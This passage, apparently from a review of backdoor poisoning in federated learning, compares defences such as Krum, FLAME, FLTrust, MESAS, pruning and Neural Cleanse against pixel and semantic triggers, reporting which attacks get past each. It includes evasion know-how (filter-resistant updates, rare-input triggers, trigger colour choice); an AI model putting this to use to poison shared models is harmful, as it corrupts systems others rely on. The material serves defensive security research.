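| FoolsGold | 86.5% (30) | 98.3% (130) | 100% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% (97) | 0.2% (0) | 0.0% | 27.9% |

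FoolsGold did badly on every measure. On CIFAR-10, about three rounds in four contained at most one attacker, so a malicious client was usually the only one in its round. FoolsGold's 10.2% accuracy without any attack suggests that it also discarded many honest clients for resembling one another.

Krum kept the patch out when attackers took part repeatedly, but it failed against scaled updates on CIFAR-10. *BackFed* explains that those updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum favors updates that are close to others. The robust learning rate also scores well on FEMNIST, but a model trained under it classified only 28% of ordinary characters correctly. On CIFAR-10, its 11.3% backdoor success rate is an average over 30 rounds, and the rate reached 100% at some point in the run.

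Surprisingly, the trimmed mean and RFA did worse than no defence. The server learning rate may be one reason. *BackFed* set it to 0.1 for the defences that use one. In a separate test with FedAvg, a low rate made the backdoor grow more slowly but last longer, and the FedAvg result on CIFAR-10 has that pattern. If some rules applied the full update while FedAvg applied only a tenth of it, the comparison makes those rules look worse than they are.

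Defences that try to identify malicious clients can also be judged by which clients they remove. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, only 4.1% of the clients FLAME removed were malicious. These rounds averaged about 1.5 attackers among ten clients, so if clients had been removed at random, about 15% of those removed would have been malicious. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. Together these figures imply that it removed about four clients per round, nearly all honest, which raised the attackers' share of the average from 15% to about 23%. This helps explain why the backdoor reached 84.2% with FLAME.

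On FEMNIST, FLAME caught 69% of malicious updates but removed far more honest updates than malicious ones. It rejected 39% of clients even in rounds with no attacker. Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, where it held the patch trigger's success rate to 12.2%, but only 26% on FEMNIST. The researchers also gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models before clustering them, caught 94% on FEMNIST but only 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on one dataset therefore did not predict which defence would work on the other.

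*BackFed* also tested triggers other than a fixed patch. Under FedAvg, splitting the patch among attackers reduced success to 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, while backdoors that relied on unusual inputs reached 46.6% and 91.6% respectively. None of the defences stopped the strongest optimised trigger, which reached 100% on CIFAR-10 even when Multi-Krum removed 82% of the malicious updates. That trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so part of its success did not come from a backdoor.

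### Better results for FLAME and FLTrust

Lian and colleagues also sampled clients at random, and their results for FLAME were much better. The table gives attack success on convolutional networks at the end of the 200-round attack, in which four clients used the complete trigger.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| Norm bound with noise | 0.4% | 66.2% | 71.5% |
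| FLAME | 0.1% | 1.7% | 27.7% |
| FLTrust, with 100 clean images | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2% | 1.4% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10, FLTrust admitted 64% of the malicious updates and still removed most of the backdoor. It probably gave those updates low trust scores, and it also limited their length. FLAME admitted only 22%, but lowered main-task accuracy to 81.5%, compared with 86.5% for FLTrust.

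Lian and colleagues used fewer attackers than *BackFed*, four clients in 100 instead of ten, and each attacker put the trigger in 5 of every 64 CIFAR-10 images instead of 20. The way the software handles running averages may also matter. Both studies used ResNet-18, which stores running averages of its internal signals alongside its weights. Lian and colleagues at first included these averages when they compared updates, and every FLAME run on CIFAR-10 broke down within eight rounds. After they left the averages out, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust admitted rose from about 26% to about 60%. The handling of these averages can therefore considerably change how strong a defence appears, but no experiment shows whether it explains the disagreement over FLAME.

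### What remains without leaked information

*BackFed* did not test FLTrust, arguing that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy aims of federated learning. Even where a server can have such data, experiments can overstate how well the defence works. If researchers take this root dataset from the clients' own data, the server's update will resemble honest updates more closely than it would in practice.

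Tusar and Sazid (2026) removed this overlap in *When Does Trust Help?*, a study of intrusion detection, where organisations jointly train a model to recognise attacks in network traffic. Ten clients held uneven data, and the server had at least 1,024 separate records. The attacker's trigger added a fixed amount to several numbers in a traffic record to make the model label the record as harmless. They ran each test six times and gave the defences no information about the trigger.

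They compared FLTrust with their own method, RepGuard, which also checks whether a client's model processes the root data in the same way as the server's model. On the first of three datasets, results depended mainly on the trigger's strength:

| Trigger strength | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| 2 or more | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

In a harsher test at strength 5, the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time with FedAvg, 93% with FLTrust and 97% with RepGuard. The malicious clients also sent reversed updates to damage the model, and the defences limited that damage. Performance on the main task, scored from 0 to 1 with all traffic classes weighted equally, rose from 0.30 with FedAvg to 0.63 with FLTrust and 0.68 with RepGuard.

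Results for strong triggers also varied between datasets. On the second dataset, the backdoor's success rate was about 100% under every defence but only 33% under FedAvg, which Tusar and Sazid attribute to a weaker classifier rather than to any resistance. On the third, FLTrust reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 58.6%, and the best version of RepGuard reduced it to 40.0%. The difference between those two defences could be chance. A pilot with three runs had shown a much larger gap, which disappeared with six runs.

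FLTrust also became less effective as attackers were added. With a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when one of ten clients was malicious and 98% of the time when two were. With RepGuard, four attackers succeeded 64% of the time.

Tusar and Sazid then let RepGuard test each client's model with the attacker's exact trigger, which reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 12%. They argue that many impressive results in earlier work depended on knowing the trigger. They did not measure the effect of overlapping data separately, so the size of that error is unknown.

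These triggers changed several numbers at once, so they are only loosely comparable to a white pixel. The study measures trigger strength on standardised data, where a strength of 1 apparently means one standard deviation. On MNIST, turning a black pixel white changes it by about 3.2 standard deviations of overall brightness, which would make this a strong trigger.

### Which defences complement each other?

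Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, explain many of these failures by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. If $\bar u_H$ is the average honest update and $\bar u_M$ the average malicious one, the distance is:

$$\delta=\lVert \bar u_H-\bar u_M\rVert$$

Filters and robust aggregation work when $\delta$ is above some threshold $\delta_1$, because distant updates stand out or hit a limit. Repairing the model works when $\delta$ is below another threshold $\delta_2$, because a small change is easy to undo without harming the main task. If $\delta_2 < \delta_1$, an attacker can succeed with a $\delta$ between them. *BackFed* reports results for the trimmed mean that are consistent with the first threshold. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 0.8% of the time with scaled updates and 82.6% with unscaled ones.

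According to the theory, a defence should therefore combine a filter with a repair method. Clustering and clipping both work against large deviations, so combining them, as FLAME does, does not protect against small ones. Fenaux and colleagues added a repair step in which the server trains the finished model further on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, with a high initial learning rate and a limit on the size of each gradient.

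When attackers knew the defence and every honest update, filters alone failed with one to four malicious clients among 20. With the repair step and eight malicious clients, FLAME held the backdoor's success rate to 14%, Krum to 27% and a third filter to 36%. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations undefeated, but they count an attack as successful only above 50%. A backdoor that works a third of the time could still be useful to an attacker. Main-task accuracy was between 75% and 80%, compared with about 85% for an undefended model. An ordinary patch backdoor succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time.

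A norm bound with the same repair failed against four malicious clients, and a median-based rule failed against two. Combining a filter with repair therefore doesn't guarantee protection, and each method's threshold has to be found by experiment.

Distance also can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the toy model's corner-pixel backdoor would be easy to repair, because it is a small change to one weight. But further training on clean digits would not change that weight. Real networks share more of their weights, and a high learning rate disturbs many of them at once, which may be why the method works on patches.

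### Pruning inactive neurons

Wu and colleagues repaired the backdoored shared model after training. Their method assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, so the server can remove those neurons with little harm. But the server has no training images to help it find these neurons, and some of the clients who could help are malicious.

They therefore had every client rank the neurons in the last convolutional layer by how strongly its own images activated them, and send the ranking to the server. The server averaged the rankings and removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. It stopped when accuracy on a small test set dropped by more than one point between checks. A client can distort the result much less with a ranking than with raw measurements. The server needs only the average, so in principle this step could work with secure aggregation.

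In the single-pixel test on digits, with 9s classified as 1s, pruning removed 22 of 50 neurons but left the backdoor working 98.7% of the time. Wu and colleagues then looked for unusually large weights in the same layer. They calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the layer's weights and set any weight outside this range to zero:

$$\mu-3\sigma\;\le\;a\;\le\;\mu+3\sigma$$

This changed 131 weights and cut attack success to 0.4%. Main-task accuracy had been 98.5% before the repair and was 97.2% after it.

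| Pixels in trigger | Attack success before repair | After pruning | After also zeroing extreme weights | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.4% | 95.2% |
| 7 | 100% | 96.9% | 32.9% | 96.8% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 96.2% |

Wu and colleagues reason that many features of a 9 support the correct label, so a small trigger needs extreme weights to outweigh them. The toy model's backdoor likewise works only once the pixel's weight exceeds 3. A larger pattern could spread the same influence over more weights, none of them extreme. That might explain the results for three and seven pixels, but not those for five and nine. Wu and colleagues kept the cutoff at three standard deviations for a fair comparison, and say a tighter one would have worked better on the two patterns that survived.

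In larger networks, zeroing extreme weights works only with the pruning step. In a small network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, zeroing alone cut average attack success from over 99% to 3.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the network with 20 and 50 neurons, it had no effect without pruning. Wu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor in the larger network used many spare neurons with moderate weights.

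### Why does pruning depend on the target label?

Wu and colleagues tried pruning alone on 18 pairs of digits. It brought attack success below 10% for only five pairs when clients ranked the neurons, and for seven when they voted on which neurons to keep. Attack success fell to 0.1% when the attacker wanted 9s read as 2s, but stayed at about 100% when the attacker wanted them read as 0s or 5s.

Their explanation is that the model sometimes uses the same neurons for the backdoor as for ordinary digits. To make the model answer "0", for example, an attack might strengthen the neurons that normally respond to round strokes. Every client with 0s reports those neurons as active, and removing them would harm the main task, so the server stops pruning before it reaches them.

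The target label can't be the only factor. For 9s read as 1s, pruning 37 neurons removed the backdoor in this set of tests, but pruning 22 did not in the single-pixel test above. For 1s read as 9s, the ranking and voting methods each removed 38 neurons, but the backdoor's success rate was 99.9% after one and 0.3% after the other. The outcome seems to depend on whether a few particular neurons are removed, which could vary between training runs even with the same label.

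On Fashion-MNIST with a single-pixel trigger, pruning alone reduced attack success to 12% or less for seven of nine target labels, but left it at 93.6% for boots labelled as shirts and 87.7% for boots labelled as bags. Zeroing extreme weights then brought attack success below 5% for every label. On average, the full repair cut attack success from 99.7% to 1.9%, but it also reduced accuracy from 88.1% to 82.5%.

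Clients can recover some of this accuracy by training the pruned model for about ten more rounds. The attacker takes part in those rounds too, so the server zeroes extreme weights again at the end. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy to 86.4% and attack success to 6.4%. On MNIST, it raised accuracy and lowered average attack success from 8.4% to 4.7%.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse repairs a model by working out what the trigger looks like. With the earlier notation, in which $m$ marks the trigger's pixels and $v$ holds their values, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model give clean images a chosen label $y^*$:

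$$\min_{m,v}\;\sum_x \ell\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot v\big),\,y^*\Big)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

The first part rewards patterns that produce the label, and the second penalises large ones. A label is suspicious if an unusually small pattern is enough to produce it. The server then adds the reconstructed pattern to clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the pattern.

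Lian and colleagues tried this on their CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images. They compared it with further training on the clean images alone and with fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then trains on the same images. These figures are for four attackers who used the complete trigger.

| Network and trigger layout | Before repair | Clean training | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse |
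|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, bars close together | 87.0% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, bars in the corners | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 35.4% |
| VGG-11, bars close together | 81.1% | 83.2% | 83.3% | 27.7% |

The first two repairs lowered accuracy by five or six points and hardly changed the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues got much better results from clean training, but they used 20 times as many images and a method designed to disturb the model more. Of the three repairs, only Neural Cleanse removed most of the backdoor, and it lowered accuracy by six to ten points.

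Removing the complete trigger did not leave a single bar working in any of the 30 models, even though models trained on separate bars often respond to one bar alone. Spreading the bars out made the split backdoor harder to remove. With one bar in each corner, it still worked 58.4% of the time after Neural Cleanse, compared with 11.7% when the bars were close together.

Neural Cleanse should easily find a single white pixel, since no trigger could have a smaller mask. Neither study tested that prediction, because Lian and colleagues used triggers of 24 pixels and Wu and colleagues did not try Neural Cleanse.

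## Does a defence tested on a pixel also stop a semantic trigger?

A defence that stops a pixel trigger does not reliably stop a semantic one, although few studies test both under the same conditions. No honest client has digits with a white corner pixel, so a server can block that trigger without losing any honest examples of it. Semantic triggers use things that honest people also photograph or write, such as sunglasses or an unusual 7. A filter strict enough to remove the attacker can therefore remove honest clients too. In one experiment, Krum kept out the attacker but also never selected any of the ten honest clients with similar photographs.

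### Two clients with slanted digits

Suppose 22 of 24 clients hold upright digits. Another is honest, but its users slant their 7s. The last is an attacker with similar slanted 7s, which it labels as 1s. Each update has three entries: the learning that all clients share, the weight that links a slant to the answer 7, and the weight that links a slant to the answer 1. If the current model considers 7 and 1 equally likely for a slanted 7, the clients might send these updates:

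| Client | Shared learning | Slant to 7 | Slant to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright digits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, slanted 7s | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attacker, slanted 7s labelled 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two updates have the same length (1.22), the same distance from an upright client's update (0.71) and the same cosine similarity to it (0.82). A filter that relies on these measurements must keep both or reject both. If it keeps both, their effects on slanted 7s cancel out, and if it rejects both, it blocks the backdoor but the model learns nothing about slanted 7s.

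The attacker is easier to recognise once the model classifies slanted 7s well. If the model already gives the right answer with 90% probability, the honest client has little to correct and sends (1, 0.1, −0.1). The attacker has to overturn that answer and sends (1, −0.9, 0.9), which is nine times as far from the upright clients' updates as the honest client's update is. A server that rejects honest minority clients early in training therefore makes later attackers harder to recognise, because it keeps the model from learning to classify slanted 7s well.

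### Sevens from Swedish church records

Wang and colleagues use the term "edge cases" for rare natural inputs, such as the 7s from old Swedish church records. Their attacker labelled 66 of these 7s as 1s and mixed them with 100 ordinary digits. The attacker did not have to edit any images, so these 7s meet even the strict definition of a semantic trigger. The simulation had 3,383 clients, of which 30 took part in each round.

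Wang and colleagues tested a norm bound, weak differential privacy, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, with an attacker taking part in one round out of ten. They give the digit results only as graphs but describe the results for two other tasks in words. When the attacker labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and trained normally, Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the backdoor, while the norm bound and RFA only slowed it down. When the attacker labelled positive tweets about a film director as negative, the backdoor got past Multi-Krum as well. Attackers who tailored their updates to the defence got past all five.

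Krum succeeded, but it also excluded honest clients in another test. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly as planes. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven, but it keeps only one update per round, so it rarely selects any given client. Multi-Krum's result is stronger evidence because it keeps most updates. It accepted clients with Southwest photographs much less often than other clients, and only when several honest clients with these photographs happened to be in the same round.

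They also measured the effect on the shared model by giving 90 clients IID shares of CIFAR-10 and adding 588 correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes to one honest client's data. All clients took part in every round. Krum rejected both the attacker and this honest client, and the shared model then recognised that airline's planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise them but also learned the backdoor.

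Adding noise involved a similar trade-off. It weakened the backdoor, but more noise reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes faster than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes.

### Rare inputs and common ones

A norm bound can stop some semantic triggers. *RoFL* compares attacks on common inputs, such as ordinary 7s and green cars, with attacks on rare ones, such as European-style 7s and Southwest planes. With one attacker in every round and no defence, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on ordinary 7s and more than 80% on green cars. A norm bound of 1 for digits and 5 for photographs prevented both attacks, with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy. Norm bounds had only a limited effect on attacks that used rare inputs.

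*RoFL* attributes this to memorisation. A model has to memorise some rare examples to classify them correctly, and it can memorise an attacker's mislabelled examples in the same way. For common inputs, honest clients supply many correct labels, and a norm bound prevents the attacker from outweighing them.

This suggests that the number of honest counter-examples matters more than whether the trigger is a meaningful property. By that standard, a white corner pixel counts as a rare input. Yet in the experiments of Naseri and colleagues, a norm bound of 3 held the white-pixel backdoor to 7% over 300 rounds. The difference may arise because a model can easily misread an unusual 7 even without an attack, so the attacker has less evidence for the correct label to overcome.

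### Can a server rule out every backdoor?

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that backdoors are hard to prevent and detect. Their main theorem concerns adversarial examples, the specially distorted inputs that fool an unmodified model. Suppose a distortion of size at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to produce the attacker's label on each of $N$ chosen inputs. Then the attacker's labels can be built into the model by changing the weights $W$ of a single layer, without affecting its answers on the other examples. The necessary change is no larger than:

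$$\lVert W-W'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{N}}{\rho}$$

Here $W'$ is the changed weights, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the examples' inputs to the layer are. With the 66 old 7s, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, the change is at most 0.81. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing backdoors is at least as hard as preventing adversarial examples, a problem that was still unsolved when they wrote.

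The theorem covers fully connected networks and assumes that the examples produce linearly independent input vectors at the layer. This is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. The digit experiment used 341,873 images, far more than the number of inputs to any layer of its small network. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that an attacker could get them into the shared model through averaging or past a defence.

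The same theorem gives a lower limit on how much the weights must change. If the attacker's inputs produce almost the same signals as ordinary inputs, the weights have to change a lot to separate them. This supports choosing unusual inputs and suggests that a slight slant would make a worse trigger than a rare style of 7.

Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network gives the correct output on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can solve all such problems in a reasonable time. This result describes the worst case and covers all inputs, even images of random noise. It doesn't mean that typical backdoors are hard to detect. Lian and colleagues, for example, used Neural Cleanse to remove most of a patch backdoor.

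The paper's third result is a backdoor that works only in a tiny region of the space of possible images, where a gradient-based search would almost certainly miss it. The paper assumes that each pixel's brightness is random and independent of the others. Its proof sketch uses images with an average brightness of at least one half, but half of all random images meet that condition. A threshold of three quarters would repair the argument, since a random 784-pixel image exceeds it with probability below $e^{-98}$. However, a defender would search near real digits, which are nothing like random noise.

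These results rule out a perfect general-purpose check. They don't determine how well a particular defence works against a particular trigger.

### Sunglasses and stop signs

In March 2026, *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi) tested natural-looking triggers against several defences. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and the clients' data were non-IID. All eight took part in every round, so the attackers supplied a quarter of the updates each time.

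In the first task, clients trained a model to recognise four hair colours. Each malicious client used an AI image editor to add sunglasses to 300 of its 1,000 portraits and labelled those 300 as black-haired. In the second, each malicious client added a small blue cap above each of 100 stop signs and labelled the images as another sign. The cap is a plausible object, but it is more like a patch than a property of the sign.

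Herath and colleagues compared their own filter-resistant attack with a simple one, in which the attackers trained on clean and triggered images without scaling their updates. The table gives attack success rates on two networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with the simple attack first and the filter-resistant one second. FilterFL, a defence from 2025, tries to remove backdoor components from the updates and needs no data on the server.

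| Rule | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 | Signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2%, 81.3% | 91.6%, 91.7% | 96.6%, 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0%, 86.5% | 84.7%, 83.6% | 97.8%, 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1%, 84.5% | 79.1%, 94.5% | 63.4%, 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3%, 59.8% | 70.3%, 80.2% | 98.8%, 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1%, 87.8% | 57.6%, 78.1% | 89.8%, 90.0% |

No defence reduced the success rate of even the simple attack below 50%. Multi-Krum helped most on traffic signs and on faces with ResNet-18, and FilterFL helped most on faces with VGG-16. FLAME weakened the simple attack on faces but not on signs. FilterFL also lowered the sign classifier's main-task accuracy. With only the six honest clients taking part, accuracy was 78.9% under FilterFL, compared with 96.8% under FedAvg.

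Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches greatly underestimate the threat. That may be true, but they didn't test a corner patch in the same set-up, so their results can't show that a sunglasses trigger is harder to stop than a patch. Multi-Krum largely stopped a patch backdoor in Lian and colleagues' tests, but only 4% of clients were malicious, and FLAME failed against a plain patch in *BackFed*.

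In a separate test with ten clients and images of faces, the filter-resistant attack succeeded more often as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. At 40%, it succeeded every time under FedAvg, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. With few attackers, it succeeded more often under Multi-Krum than under FedAvg.

The success rates on faces may also include errors that the backdoor didn't cause. Dark sunglasses could make even a model trained without poisoned data more likely to predict "black hair", and the tables don't show how often such a model does so on the edited portraits.

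### Changing only the colour

In their June 2026 follow-up, *Color Matters*, Herath and colleagues changed only the accessory's colour. The colour closer to the target hair colour worked better without a defence, and also when they used Multi-Krum against the filter-resistant attack, with two malicious clients among ten:

| Trigger and attacker's aim | Black accessory | White accessory |
|---|---|---|
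| Mask, black hair labelled blond | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask, blond hair labelled black | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, black hair labelled blond | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair labelled black | 97.7% | 94.9% |

Colour changed the success rate by 3 to 14 points. The largest difference is the least certain, because results for the black mask on black-haired people had a standard deviation of 35 points. But the colour with the higher success rate matched the target in all four comparisons.

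A single reported success rate therefore describes one version of a trigger with one target label. A researcher who tested Multi-Krum only with a black mask would get 72% or almost 100%, depending on which hair colour the attacker chose as the target label. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, the simple attack's success rates under the trimmed mean and FedAvg differed by one to seven percentage points. Changing the trigger's colour can make as large a difference, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one defence works better than another unless it appears with several versions of the trigger.

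The two studies also report different success rates for what seems to be nearly the same attack. Both added sunglasses to portraits, trained ResNet-18 with FedAvg and used "black hair" as the target. The simple attack succeeded 77% of the time in the March study but 97% in the June study with black sunglasses, even though the attackers' share was a fifth in June and a quarter in March. The June study edited only portraits of blond people, while the March trigger was apparently not limited to one hair colour.

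A defence that stops one pixel trigger can also fail against another. In the digit experiments of Ozdayi and colleagues, the median with a norm bound stopped a logo but not a plus sign.

### Checking six properties of each update

The best evidence that one defence can stop both kinds of trigger comes from Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*. Their defence, MESAS, assumes that a malicious update that looks normal by one measure will look unusual by another. The server does the following:

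1. It takes six measurements for each client, for the whole model and for each layer. These are the length of the update, the angle between the client's model and the shared one, the number of parameters that increased, the variance of the client's parameters, and the smallest and largest changes.
2. For each measurement, it runs statistical tests to check whether the clients' values are spread evenly around the median.
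3. If they are not, it splits the clients into two groups by that measurement and marks the smaller group as malicious.
4. It removes the marked clients and repeats the process until the tests find nothing unusual.

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The model had trained for 50 honest rounds, and they measured the backdoor after one poisoned round. The table compares three triggers: a small square of coloured pixels, cars in front of striped walls, and Southwest planes labelled as trucks.

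| Defence | Pixel patch | Striped walls | Southwest planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 60% | 6.6% |
| Norm bound | 42.8% | 60% | 6.6% |
| Norm bound with noise | 60.7% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Median | 44.6% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.1% | 100% | 18.9% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 60% | 18.9% |
| FoolsGold | 1.9% | 0% | 2.6% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 0% | 5.1% |
| MESAS | 1.9% | 0% | 2.6% |

MESAS and FoolsGold did well against all three triggers. The median had no effect on the patch backdoor but apparently removed the striped-wall one, so testing only pixel triggers would have understated its effectiveness. Multi-Krum's poor results are less surprising, because Krum's guarantee requires more than 20 clients when nine are malicious.

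The semantic results are much weaker evidence than the pixel results. All the striped-wall figures are multiples of 20%, which suggests there were only five test images. If so, the difference between 60% and 0% is three photographs. The Southwest-plane attack hardly worked even without a defence. Its percentages fit a test set of 196 images, so MESAS reduced successes from 13 to 5.

The comparison also avoids the main difficulty with semantic triggers. All honest clients had IID data with the striped-wall images removed, so an unusual update was good evidence of an attack.

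MESAS did handle very uneven data in an experiment with the pixel patch, where it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 77% to 2%. The other defences left it between 53% and 90%. However, Krauß and Dmitrienko set the significance level of MESAS's statistical tests at 0.0001 for IID data and 0.03 for the most uneven data, and they acknowledge that new tasks may require different values. A server that doesn't know how uneven its clients' data is would have trouble choosing a level.

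They also report that attackers who adapted to each defence could evade the alternatives but not MESAS. Still, more measurements do not always separate honest clients from attackers. In the slanted-digit example, the honest client and the attacker send updates with the same length, number of increases, and smallest and largest changes. Only the angle and the variance could differ, because they also depend on the model's current parameters.

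### What carries over to a rotated digit?

Sideways digits are rare in ordinary MNIST, so a sideways-digit trigger is more like the old Swedish 7s than the green cars. Honest clients would do little to correct the backdoor, and a norm bound might only slow it down. If many honest clients hold sideways digits, as in Rotated MNIST, a norm bound should work better because the attacker has to outweigh those clients' correct labels.

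The hardest case for a filter is probably when only a few honest clients have sideways digits. Their updates are unusual enough for Krum to reject, but too few to correct the backdoor through plain averaging, as in the toy model when 1% of honest images were sideways.

Some defences work against pixel triggers because of properties that a rotation lacks. The median blocks the toy model's corner-pixel trigger because honest clients never change that pixel's weight, but they do change the weights that respond to strokes. Zeroing extreme weights worked against a single-pixel trigger, but a rotation affects the whole digit and could spread its influence over many moderate weights.

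Neural Cleanse cannot directly reconstruct a trigger that turns digits on their sides, because no single pattern written onto every image can rotate both a 4 and a 7. It might still find some pattern that produces the attacker's label.

A server that suspects a rotation trigger can look for it more easily by turning a few clean digits through a full circle and checking whether one label becomes unusually common at some angle. The traffic-sign model in *Just Rotate it* responded to a wide range of angles around 90°, so if digits behave similarly, testing every 15° would probably be enough to find a quarter-turn trigger. The server would also need to compare the results with those from an honestly trained model.

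Success rates for sunglasses, planes or old 7s cannot replace a measurement on rotated digits. In *Just Rotate it*, a 15° rotation was a much weaker trigger than a 45° one, so the angle may matter at least as much as colour did for the masks. A defence that stops digits rotated by 15° could still fail at 90°.
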